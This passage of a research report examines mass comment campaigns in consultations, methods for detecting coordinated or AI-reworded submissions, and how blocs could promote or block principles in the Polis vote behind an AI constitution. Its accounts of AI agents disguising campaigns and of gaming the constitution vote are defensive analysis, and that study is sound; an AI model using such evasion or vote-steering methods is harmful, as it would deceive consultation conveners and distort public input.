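People inside the air district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said they "made a massive difference". Klink has a reason to advertise his success, but the insiders' view deserves some weight. The vote was 7–5, so the outcome would have been reversed if two members had changed sides.

The board was under other pressures too. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. A federal prosecutor had warned of a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the board meeting, many of them worried about cost. The emails could have decided the vote or just given members a convenient reason for a vote they already intended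 to cast.

A comparison of many rules would face the same difficulty, because campaigns usually form around already controversial proposals. Marcum and Paine examined 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 dockets and found that a few dockets attracted very large responses, while almost none received close to the mean of about 317 comments. Huge responses are becoming more common, with total comments rising from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. If agencies withdrew proposals that drew 100,000 comments more often than those that drew ten, the campaigns might be the cause, but so might the lawsuits, lobbying and press coverage that came with them.

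Agencies could make the effect of mass campaigns easier to study by recording why they changed each part of a proposal. Researchers could then compare a campaign's requests with the changes, and check whether the same requests succeeded when only one person made them. If an argument worked equally well in a single letter, sending 20,000 copies probably added little.

The result of the comparison might depend on the decision-maker. A US agency can lose in court for ignoring a significant argument, so its lawyers have reason to look for the best argument among the comments. An elected board member may care more about how many voters are angry. Organisers who understand this will send a detailed submission to the agency's lawyers and a large number of comments to the politicians.

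### A procedure for reading the comments

The cases above suggest the following order of work for an office that receives a mass campaign.

1. Keep every original and give it a number. Record submissions, claimed signatures and confirmed people separately.
2. Group identical and nearly identical comments. Similarity algorithms can do most of this, but a person should check samples from each group.
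3. Read one full copy from each group, then everything that individual senders added or changed.
4. Log each distinct argument once, with its supporting evidence and the numbers of the comments that contain it. Use the same log for templates and individual letters.
5. Contact a random sample of the people named, if the office intends to report how many took part. Report how many did not reply.
6. Answer the arguments in writing and record any change that each one caused.
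7. Publish the count of people and the list of arguments in separate parts of the report.

Steps 3 and 4 require the most judgement. In the earlier example, 2,000 people object, in identical words, that a rule against medical answers from chatbots would harm people in remote areas. Suppose 40 of them add something of their own. Thirty-one say they strongly agree, six describe long journeys to a clinic, and three point out that the rule would also block advice on giving medicine to farm animals. The log should then contain two arguments, the template's objection about remote areas and the point about farm animals. The six accounts of journeys are evidence for the first argument, and the 31 statements of agreement belong in the count of people.

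In the published report, the first part might read: "We received 2,300 submissions, 2,000 of which used one template. We contacted 100 people at random. Of these, 80 confirmed they had taken part, none denied it, and 20 did not reply. These figures do not estimate public opinion." The second part would list the arguments by subject, with the office's answers. Ordering them by number of senders would give weight to the count again and put the point about farm animals at the bottom.

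The UK progress statement disclosed the number of templates, explained that the result partly reflected a large response from the creative industries, and described how opinion differed between that sector and technology companies. But it gave only one set of percentages, which combined template and individual responses. Officials had already identified the templates, so a second set without them would have taken little extra work and would have shown readers how much the templates affected the result.

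### AI summaries of repeated comments

An office that receives a million comments will be tempted to have an AI model summarise them. Repetition could then influence the summary even if nobody asks the model to count how often each view appears.

One reason is that software often has to divide a large file into batches, summarise each batch and then summarise the summaries. Suppose it splits 10,000 comments into 100 random batches, and 2,000 of the comments come from one campaign. Each batch will contain about 20 copies, so the campaign's argument will probably appear in all 100 summaries. An objection that only one person made can appear in at most one. When the model combines the summaries, it may reasonably treat the campaign's argument as a main theme and leave out the single objection, even though that objection could be the one a court would expect the agency to answer.

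Removing exact copies first solves the simplest version of this problem, but it misses copies that AI has reworded.

A safer design has the model read each comment separately and extract its arguments for the log, so copies can't affect how it reads other comments. A second step merges entries that make the same argument, and the model summarises only the merged log. A person needs to check the merging, since a careless merge could fold the point about farm animals into a general entry on access to medical advice.

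The effect of repetition on a summary will depend on the model, its instructions and how the comments are batched, so an office should test its own system before relying on it. It can hide ten distinctive objections among 1,000 varied comments and ask for a summary. It can then run the summary again with 200 copies of one minor comment added, and a third time with those copies replaced by 200 AI-reworded versions. If the minor comment becomes more prominent, or fewer of the ten objections appear, the system is giving weight to repetition. The office should repeat each run several times, because a model can produce different summaries of the same material.

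## Detecting coordination among real people

An office can group copies only if it can recognise them, which is easy when supporters paste the same paragraph and hard when each of them, or an AI model, rewrites it. The office can also look at what else the senders did and how they reached the consultation. All of this is evidence about whether people acted independently, but it may not reveal whether they were sincere, because sincere and insincere supporters can leave exactly the same traces.

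### Comparing the text

Software finds exact copies by comparing submissions while ignoring capitalization and punctuation. To find edited copies, it has to measure how much the wording overlaps. For example, if a campaign's template is "People in remote areas need medical answers from chatbots at night" and a supporter sends "People in remote areas need medical answers from chatbots, especially at night," the added word prevents an exact match.

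The software splits each sentence into overlapping two-word sequences, such as "people in", "in remote" and "remote areas". The template has 10, the supporter's version has 11, and 9 appear in both. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts combined, so this pair scores 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. Identical texts score 1. Longer sequences produce fewer accidental matches, but an inserted word changes more of the sequences. With five-word sequences, the same pair scores 0.5.

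Jaccard similarity also drops when a supporter adds their own text to the template, and those are the copies an office most needs to read. If someone pastes the template and then writes 40 words about the drive to the nearest clinic, the score falls to 0.2, because the addition brings in 40 sequences that the template lacks. An office should therefore also calculate what share of the template's sequences each comment contains, which in this example is still 100%.

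Comparing every pair of comments becomes impractical as the number of comments grows. Ten thousand comments form about 50 million pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. Hashing reduces each text to short codes that similar texts tend to share, so software only has to compare likely matches.

None of these methods would catch a supporter who writes, "After dark, a chatbot may be the only source of health advice for anyone living far from a town." This sentence shares no two-word sequence with the template, so it scores 0. Embeddings can help. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software usually compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

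The reworded sentence would probably score as very similar to the template, but so would a comment from a rural doctor who had never heard of the campaign. Embeddings measure whether two people made the same point, and in a consultation many people will make the same point independently because they are all responding to the same proposal.

### Linking people by what they do

Investigators can use behaviour to connect submissions whose wording differs. Mannocci and colleagues surveyed 125 papers on coordinated behaviour and found that most detection methods build a network of accounts. Software links two accounts if both did the same thing, such as sharing the same web page or reposting the same message, often within a set time of each other. Many methods give a link more weight if few other people did the same thing, since two people who cite an obscure blog are more likely to have a common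 source than two who cite the BBC. The software then removes weak links and looks for tightly connected groups.

In a vote on AI principles, the shared actions would be votes. Suppose each person votes on 40 of 200 statements. If the statements were assigned at random, two people would have about eight in common, and a pair with 30 in common would look suspicious. But Polis does not choose statements at random, and two strangers who log in during the same hour may see much the same list.

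A fair test of whether two people coordinated compares them with others who saw the same statements and hold similar views. An analyst can shuffle votes among those people thousands of times and count how often a shuffled pair matches as closely as the real one. Even then, some independent pairs will match by luck. A group of 332 people contains 54,946 pairs, so a test that wrongly links one independent pair in 1,000 would link about 55 of them. X faces the same problem when it looks for Community Notes raters whose ratings are too closely correlated.

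Mannocci and colleagues complain that the field lacks agreed models of how independent users behave, and that researchers usually choose their cut-offs arbitrarily. They also found no study devoted to coordination that was authentic, spontaneous and harmless. A convener therefore has little evidence for deciding how much similarity is normal among sincere volunteers.

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) treats detection as a statistical test against chance and gives an example of why the comparison group matters. Earlier studies suggested that different states were coordinating with each other, but 2025 research that included ordinary accounts as controls found no statistical evidence of this. The paper also calculates that combining M kinds of behaviour divides the detection threshold by √M, so using four kinds instead of one would halve it.

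### Activists in the 2019 UK election

For *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues collected 11.3 million tweets by 1.2 million users in the month before the vote. They studied the 10,782 users who retweeted most and linked pairs who had retweeted the same tweets, giving more weight to less popular tweets.

They kept links that were unusually strong for the accounts concerned, rather than setting one minimum strength for all links. For example, if an account has ten links and one carries 40% of their total weight, dividing that weight at random would give that link at least as large a share only about 1% of the time. They then raised the cut-off in small steps to see which groups stayed connected.

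The large Labour and Conservative groups each had a tightly coordinated core and many loosely connected members. The most coordinated groups were small sets of activists and political antagonists. One opposed the loan charge, a tax on disguised pay. Another, Backto60, campaigned for women born in the 1950s who lost out when the UK raised women's state pension age to match men's. A third attacked Labour over antisemitism.

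Coordination had almost no relationship with signs of automation. In Backto60, Twitter had suspended a smaller share of the more coordinated members than of the less coordinated ones, which Nizzoli and colleagues took as a possible sign of a genuine grassroots movement. The strongest coordination was among people campaigning about their own taxes and pensions, so treating it as the most suspicious would have singled them out first.

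The cut-off also made a large difference. A fixed minimum similarity of 0.9, which earlier researchers had used, would have left only six links in the network. The study gives no accuracy figure because nobody had a list of the users who had coordinated.

### How accurate the methods are

Twitter provided such a list for another kind of campaign when it published the accounts it had suspended for taking part in state-backed operations. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, compared 9,663 of these accounts with 158,822 ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. Their data included 49 million tweets and covered operations from six countries.

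The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Detection based on any one of five kinds of behaviour, with settings from earlier research, scored between 0.47 and 0.61. With the best settings, scores ranged from 0.52 for similar text to 0.72 for shared links. Combining all five behaviours in one network and scoring accounts by how central they were gave 0.84, and a model trained on labelled accounts reached 0.95.

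A trained model may do much worse on a campaign it has not seen. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) used more than 160 million tweets from ten state-attributed campaigns and four ordinary groups: members of the US Congress, UK members of parliament, security researchers and random users. Its model classified each group's activity over a day or week. The model achieved an F1 score of 0.98 on new activity from campaigns in its training data, but at best 0.71 on unfamiliar campaigns. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of campaign activity that the model finds. In that best case, the model found 88% of the campaign activity, but 40% of its alarms were false.

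The labels also contain errors. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) tests its method against Twitter's lists and notes that a real campaign Twitter had missed would count as a false alarm. For a convener, the larger problem is that these lists contain state-backed operations, many of which used fake accounts. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the same methods would find sincere supporters who each act once.

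### What AI rewording hides

Template matching depends on people keeping the template's words, and cyborg propaganda has an AI model replace them.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured the effect by inventing campaigns, so that they knew every member. They started with 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels, covering the conflicts in the Middle East between March and August 2025. They added sets of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to the data, without posting anything to Telegram. An AI model wrote about ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel, and usually four more that promoted the campaign's message.

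| Signal | AUC before disguise | Disguise | AUC after disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the message | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95–0.97 | Channels spread their posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared link | 1.00 | Channels leave the link out | No better than guessing |
| Similar meaning (embeddings) | 1.00 | Channels reword, and half write in Russian | 1.00 |
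| Similar meaning (embeddings) | 1.00 | Channels post one vague message a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Matching on overlapping words still partly worked. It scored 0.86 to 0.93 when the campaign's message named an invented organisation, but 0.74 to 0.80 when the message was vague. Rare names tend to survive rewording, and unusual statistics and mistakes should too. If 300 differently worded comments all cite the same wrong clause number, they probably have a common source, although that source could be a newspaper article.

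Even the scores of 0.87 to 0.94 for quiet campaigns are less useful than they look. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel, because some ordinary channels resembled each other more closely than the campaign channels did. When set to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest of these campaigns, the embedding method also flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels. It wrongly flagged about 30% of channels offering alternative geopolitical commentary, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli channels. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Ordinary channels were most likely to look like a campaign if they relayed the same news agencies or echoed each other.

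Coordination is probably harder to detect in a consultation than in this test. Even a quiet channel posted the campaign's message 14 times in two weeks, while most people comment on a proposal once. Commenters also discuss the same proposal, and many will ask a chatbot to help them write, so their comments may look alike even without coordination.

In a second test, AI agents wrote the ordinary channels' posts as well, and the embedding method's AUC for a reworded campaign fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, the method had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones. The typical ordinary channel scored about 40 times higher for similarity to other channels than in the real data. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than before, which explains part of the drop in AUC, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis consider the similarity of the ordinary channels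 much more important.

Simple matching is still worth running, because many organisers don't disguise their campaigns. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found campaigns that relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting. But a search that finds no copies is no longer good evidence that people wrote independently. Behavioural signals may become less reliable too, since Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train AI agents to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

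### Finding out how people came to take part

Rewording a message with AI does not change how the sender heard about the consultation. Referral data show which page or message brought someone to the website. The simplest way to collect them is to give each organisation that publicises the consultation its own link, ending in a code that the website stores with each submission.

Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 participants arrive through one association's link, and 95% of them support a proposed principle, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall support is then 56.5%. Publishing all three percentages would show readers how much of the majority came through the association, without anyone judging whether two comments sound alike.

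Campaigns can easily go undetected in referral data. People search for the website or forward the plain address to friends, and an organiser who wants to stay hidden can send out the plain address from the start. Arrival times help a little because a mass email usually produces a sudden rise in submissions, but a television report does too.

The convener can also ask on the form whether an organisation suggested taking part and whether it supplied any of the text. Sincere supporters have little reason to hide this unless a yes would count against them. If the convener announces that it will discount anyone who says yes, campaigns will tell their supporters to say no.

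An office can learn more by contacting a random sample of submitters and asking whether they sent the comment, who wrote it, how they heard about the consultation and what they think of the proposal. Suppose the office finds 400 similar comments and calls 60 of the senders at random. Fifty answer, and 45 of them say a trade union supplied the text. If those 50 are typical, the union supplied the text for between about 79% and 96% of the 400 comments.

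This works only if most people reply. The South Coast air district received five replies to 172 enquiries, so it learned little. It also requires contact details, so a convener that lets people vote anonymously would have to put the questions on the voting site. Some people may not remember, or may never have known, that a message they saw on social media came from a campaign.

### What a wrong flag costs

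Suppose a consultation receives 10,000 comments, of which 500 are coordinated. A detector correctly flags 90% of these, or 450, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,500, or 190. Of the 640 comments it flags, about 30% are therefore independent. The share is this high because the 2% error rate applies to a group 19 times the size of the campaign.

The next table keeps the detector the same and changes the size of the campaign.

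| Coordinated comments out of 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Independent share of flagged comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 190 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 2% |

A detector is therefore least trustworthy when few comments are coordinated, and the office does not know beforehand which row applies. Its error rates may also be worse. If it caught 80% of coordinated comments and wrongly flagged 16.6% of independent ones, as in the hardest quiet campaign on Telegram, the office would flag 1,977 of the 10,000 comments, and 80% of those would be independent.

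If the office deletes the 640 flagged comments, it loses 190 from people who acted alone and 450 from people who may well have meant what they sent. It also keeps 50 coordinated comments that the detector missed. The losses could fall mostly on one community. If 100 of the 190 came from 500 members of a close-knit profession, the office would delete 20% of that profession's independent comments and only 1% of everyone else's.

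If the office instead groups each flagged comment with the ones it resembles, everything stays in the record. A wrong match does little harm as long as someone reads what differs within each group, and staff can correct it later. An office can therefore use a loose cut-off for grouping, but it should use a strict one, along with supporting evidence from referral data or interviews, before it publicly attributes comments to a campaign.

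Interviews can also test the detector. If 100 randomly chosen senders of flagged comments all reply, the office can estimate the share of flagged comments that were independent to within about nine percentage points. Coordinated comments that the detector missed are harder to count. In the example, only 50 of the 9,360 unflagged comments are coordinated, so a random sample of 200 would contain one on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. If the office found none, it could conclude only that the detector had probably missed fewer than about 140.

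### People who resemble each other without organising

Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days on which their model most often mistook an ordinary group for a state campaign. On two of them, members of the US Congress were responding to the 2019 State of the Union address and to the president's declaration of a national emergency. On another, UK members of parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday. On each of these three days, the politicians shared a profession and were reacting to the same event. The other seven days had no obvious explanation.

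Something similar could easily happen in a consultation. If a nursing magazine runs an article about a draft rule on medical chatbots, dozens of rural nurses may cite the same study in the same week and use the same professional terms without any organiser asking them to. Axelrod and Paolillo (2025), in *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections*, note that motivated people can converge on a common aim independently, which makes them hard to distinguish from people with a hidden organisation behind them. A very strict cut-off for flagging coordination would wrongly flag fewer of the nurses, but it would also miss more organised groups.

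People whom a campaign has persuaded are even harder to classify. In the tests where AI agents ran the ordinary channels, Antonakaki and Ioannidis let some of those agents see the campaign's posts. Between 10 and 15 ordinary channels then repeated the message in their own posts, and the embedding method flagged 6 to 11 of them. A person who reads a campaign's leaflet, agrees with it and writes a letter is in a similar position. The letter's independence depends on what the person thought before reading the leaflet, which can't be determined from the letter's wording or timing.

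These methods were not designed to determine whether people sincerely hold the opinions they submit. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. A nurse who pastes in her union's paragraph may have held that view for twenty years and be more committed to it than someone who writes an original comment on impulse.

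## Building an AI constitution from statement votes

In a statement vote, a campaign doesn't need to write anything, because its supporters can all press "agree" on the same sentence. The effect of those votes depends on how the organisers turn them into rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, published the whole procedure for an experiment they ran in 2023, so readers can work out where a campaign could have changed the result.

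### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Huang and colleagues invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, because pilot runs without this filter had attracted spam. The filter also excluded people with no interest in AI, at a time when only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. The experiment then ran as follows:

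1. The organisers wrote 21 seed statements, so that the first participants had something to vote on.
2. Participants voted on statements one at a time. They had to cast at least 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before they could add a statement.
3. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275.
4. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.)
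5. Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups, and the organisers gave each statement a group-aware consensus (GAC) score, which is high only if every group tends to agree.
6. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723.
7. Three people merged similar statements, and the organisers reworded the results as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."
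8. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting 75 principles and an otherwise identical model on its own constitution.

The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. However, the public's model, whose list of principles included "Choose the response that is least scary," declined to tell a very scary story about death, while the other model told one. The researchers wrote their prompts to bring out such differences, so the example doesn't show how often they occur. It does suggest that a campaign could change a model's behaviour by getting a single principle onto the list.

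### How Polis forms opinion groups

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software sorts people. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, with agreement recorded as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. In Anthropic's experiment, at least 86% of the table for the 275 statements must have been blank.

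Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which participants differ most and gives each person a position on a two-dimensional map. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the centre. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C ÷ Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements ends up 2.7 times as far from the centre. The software generally leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.

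Finally, an algorithm called k-means groups people who are close together on the map. The software tries two to five groups and chooses the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how well the groups explain the data, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *K-means*. The software switches to a new number of groups only after that number has scored best four times in a row.

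A two-dimensional map leaves out most of the disagreement. In Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, the first dimension, which separated Uber's supporters from its opponents, accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, and the second for 6%. People who differ from everyone else on only a few statements may therefore not stand out on the map, in which case the software will count them as part of a larger group.

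The groups also depend on the order in which votes arrive, because each update starts from the previous grouping. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes of 112 conversations without that history, the number of groups changed in 42 and rose in 33 of those. Grossi (2026) adds in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that principal component analysis is not designed for binary data such as agree and disagree votes. Two competent analysts could therefore find different groups in the same votes, which would change the scores.

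### The group-aware consensus score

The score of a statement s is the product, across opinion groups g, of each group's estimated probability of agreeing with it:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and just misses the cut-off of 0.723. If the groups are the same size and 90% of one but only 20% of the other agree, the statement has an overall majority of 55% but scores only 0.18. The formula is meant to give such statements low scores, and Small and colleagues present it as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) therefore treats Polis as a form of bridging-based ranking. Polis works with separate groups, however, while Community Notes uses matrix factorization to place raters on a continuous scale.

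The formula does not include group size, so a group of 50 people counts as much as a group of 950. The number of groups does affect the score. To score 0.723, a statement with equal support in every group needs 85% agreement if there are two groups, 90% if there are three and 94% if there are five.

Polis estimates each probability as (1 + agree votes) ÷ (2 + all votes). "All votes" includes passes, so passing on a statement lowers the estimate as much as disagreeing does. If nobody in a group has voted on a statement, the estimate is one half.

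### Promoting a statement that one group dislikes

Suppose 90% of group A and 20% of group B agree with a statement, which gives it a score of 0.18. Group B has 500 members, and all of them have voted on it. To reach 0.723, agreement in group B has to rise to 0.723 ÷ 0.9, or 80.3%. If x supporters join group B and all agree with the statement, the campaign needs

(100 + x) ÷ (500 + x) ≥ 0.803

which takes about 1,534 people, more than took part in the whole experiment. This assumes that the software puts every newcomer in group B, that group A stays at 90% and that nobody else changes group. It also leaves out the added 1 and 2 in Polis's estimate, which would raise the answer by only three people.

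Getting all the newcomers into group B is the hardest part. The software groups people by all their votes, and people who like this statement probably vote like group A on other subjects too. If they all end up in group A, the score can't rise above 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2, however many of them there are. To count towards group B, they would have to share its other opinions or pretend to. The newcomers might also form their own group, since 1,534 people who vote alike would outnumber everyone else, and agreement in group B would stay at 20%. A campaign whose supporters vote sincerely therefore has little chance of promoting a statement that another group dislikes.

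The calculation changes if participants see only some of the statements. In the experiment, people voted on at most 14% of the 275 statements on average, so about 70 of the 500 members of group B would have voted on this one. A campaign would then need only about 215 additional agree votes. If its members also stopped after 38 votes each, it would still need roughly 1,500 people. If they voted on all 275 statements, 215 people would be enough. An organiser could tell supporters to keep voting until the campaign's statement appears.

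### Blocking a popular statement

Suppose 90% of each of the two groups agree with a statement, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and qualifies. A bloc then joins whose votes differ enough that the software treats it as a third group, and 30% of its members agree with the statement. If the original groups don't change, the score falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243.

The published method sets no minimum size for a group. If 50 people with these opinions were counted as part of group A, which has 500 members, agreement there would fall only to 84.5%, and the statement would still qualify with a score of 0.76. The same votes could block the statement if the software put those 50 people in a separate group.

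Blocking a statement can take few people even without a third group. If 61 people join one of the original groups of 500 and all vote against the statement, its score drops from 0.81 to just below the cut-off of 0.723. Promoting the statement in the previous example took about 25 times as many people, partly because its score started at 0.18, much further from the cut-off.

Members of a blocking campaign also have less need to vote insincerely, because people who share an unusual set of opinions tend to end up in the same group, and each group has something close to a veto. This protects a minority that a principle would harm, but it gives a small organised bloc the same power, and readers can't tell the two apart from the score.

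A new group can even block a statement it likes. The next table shows what happens to the statement with 90% support in both original groups, using Polis's estimate for the third group.

| Third group's votes on the statement | Estimated agreement | Statement's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.405 |
| 3 agree | 80% | 0.648 |
| 7 agree | 89% | 0.720 |
| 8 agree | 90% | 0.729 |
| 30 agree, 70 disagree | 30% | 0.246 |

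If the third group casts fewer than eight votes, the statement fails even if all of those votes are in favour. A convener should therefore check how many votes each group cast on a statement before rejecting it.

These examples treat 0.723 as fixed, but in the experiment it was the score of the last statement needed to reach 95 ideas. If a third group had agreed with every statement at a rate of 30%, all the scores would have fallen by the same proportion and the same statements would have qualified. To block one statement, the bloc would have needed to oppose it more strongly than the others, while still voting differently enough to form a group. Opposing a whole topic, such as every statement about refusing dangerous requests, might do both.

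### What repeated principles do in training

A campaign might also try to get several versions of its principle onto the list. Whether that helps depends on how the developer uses the list in training.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that Anthropic used. A model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticises and revises its answers according to a principle. In a later stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. Those choices train a second model, which scores answers during the reinforcement learning that follows. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for each stage and drew a single principle at random for each revision and each comparison.

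If the list has 75 different principles and each is equally likely to be drawn, training uses any one of them in 1 ÷ 75, or 1.3%, of draws. If the list has ten copies of one principle and 74 others, training uses the repeated principle in 10 ÷ 84, or 11.9%, of draws. The table applies these rates to the training that Bai and colleagues describe, with 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and four revisions for each provocative prompt.

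| | One copy | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draws | 1.3% | 11.9% |
| Comparisons that use the principle | about 2,440 | about 21,770 |
| Comparisons that use each of the other principles | about 2,440 | about 2,180 |
| Chance of using the principle at least once in four revisions | 5% | 40% |

This assumes that every draw is independent, that each entry has the same chance of being drawn, and that nobody has merged the copies. The original paper describes independent random draws. Huang and colleagues followed its method and say they did not weight some statements more than others.

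Drawing a principle nine times as often may not give it nine times the influence on the model. A principle matters only when it changes which answer is chosen, and many principles would lead to the same choice when one answer is obviously harmful. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles did not significantly affect how harmless the revised answers were, but they did not test copies of a single principle. A developer could measure the effect by training two small models on lists that differ only in the number of copies of one principle.

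Huang and colleagues merged similar statements to prevent repetition from giving an idea more weight, but this only partly worked. They reduced the 13 statements they list under reliability, factuality and honesty to eight principles, which together account for 10.7% of draws, almost as much as the ten copies in the example. Such overlap does not require coordination, since many people care about honesty and describe it in slightly different ways. Anthropic's own constitution was also repetitive, using the word "harmless" six times.

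The organisers could have reduced the effect by drawing a topic first and then a principle within it. Someone would still have to decide whether admitting to flaws and avoiding misinformation belong to the same topic. Voting theorists call such near-copies clones and have studied rules that ignore them.

### Where the organisers' choices mattered

Several of the organisers' decisions made a campaign harder to run, but also gave the organisers influence over the result.

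| Choice | How it protects the result | How it can steer the result |
|---|---|---|
| Seed statements | They show people how to write a usable statement | The first voters see the organisers' ideas |
| 30 votes before submitting | It discourages copies and nonsense | People with more patience contribute more statements |
| Moderation | It removes copies and abuse | Staff decide what is relevant |
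| Cut-off | Staff don't pick individual statements | A different cut-off admits different statements |
| Merging | It limits the draws that copies receive | Staff decide which differences in meaning to keep |

The seeds seem to have had little direct advantage. Nine of the 21 (43%) are recognisable in the final constitution, while slightly fewer than half of all statements qualified. None of the eight seeds that the organisers had marked as potentially controversial appears in anything like its original wording. These figures fit Huang and colleagues' view that the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, although seeds may also have prompted participants to write similar statements.

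Moderation had a much larger effect, leaving only 24% of the submitted statements. By comparison, conveners rejected about 45% of participants' statements overall in the conversations Gelauff studied. Anthropic and CIP set their criteria in advance, but their paper does not report how many statements they removed for each reason. If most of the removed statements were duplicates, moderation was a strong defence against repetition. Judgements of relevance are more open to dispute. For example, the moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything, but that reason would not apply to a model that can send email.

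Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off had no independent justification. They chose it so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's, which made the two models easier to compare. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off. If the scores above the median were evenly spread, lowering the cut-off to 0.70 would have admitted about a dozen more statements. An organiser who sees the scores before choosing the cut-off can include or exclude a particular statement without changing any votes, so it is better to publish the rule before voting begins.

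Publishing each merge also makes the result easier to check. Huang and colleagues did this, and their table shows, for example, that three statements about disability became one principle. However, they mistakenly printed the statements about asking users for clarification in the row on diversity, so the table does not show what they merged there. They also released the anonymised data.

### Criticism of Polis

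The scoring formula favours statements that nobody objects to. The 75 principles include "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable", which give a model very little guidance. They include neither of two opposing statements, one putting the common good first and the other individual liberty. The public clearly disagreed about which should come first, but the constitution left the model to resolve that disagreement.

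A campaign could exploit this by making its demand sound uncontroversial. Small and colleagues note that wording changed the result in Taiwan's Uber consultation, where opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Similarly, a campaign against refusals might find little support for "The AI should answer every question" but win both groups' support for "The AI should respect human autonomy". It could then argue that the second principle requires the first.

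In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) raises a more basic objection, that Polis creates "illusions of consensus" by finding patterns in votes on isolated statements rather than having people work out an agreement. She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, the leader of a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial. He saw no substantive connection between the statements the software had labelled as consensus.

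This objection is weaker for a list of principles, because principles can be useful without being connected to each other. But it still applies when principles conflict. Participants in Anthropic's experiment never had to say what a model should do when being helpful conflicts with obeying the law, and Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation of the study.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people may prefer a different method. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

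### Attempts to mobilise voters

The organisers of the Uber consultation recruited participants themselves. They invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of different genders and from different regions. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 remained after the organisers removed those who had cast too few votes. Small and colleagues report no outside campaign.

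Inviting both sides was a sensible way to find out what they could agree on, but it meant that the size of each side could not be used to estimate public opinion. In *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, Nishio translates an account by Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's digital minister, in which four opinion groups soon merged into two, one with 45% of the participants. The agreement that Uber drivers should carry liability insurance is more robust than the group sizes, because both groups supported it and its GAC score does not depend on which group is larger.

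Organised groups can also respond quickly. Aufstehen's consultation of its own supporters received 26% of its responses in the first 24 hours. A campaign that moved as quickly in an open conversation could gain the full advantage of early votes described earlier.

Gelauff excluded two of the 271 conversations he collected because of concerns about vote integrity, but he does not say a campaign was responsible. None of these accounts documents an outside group using real supporters to take over a Polis conversation. This absence is weak evidence that such takeovers have not happened, because the exported data do not record how people heard about a conversation. Polis also normally recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it can return as a new participant. A convener could learn more by requiring a login and collecting referral data.

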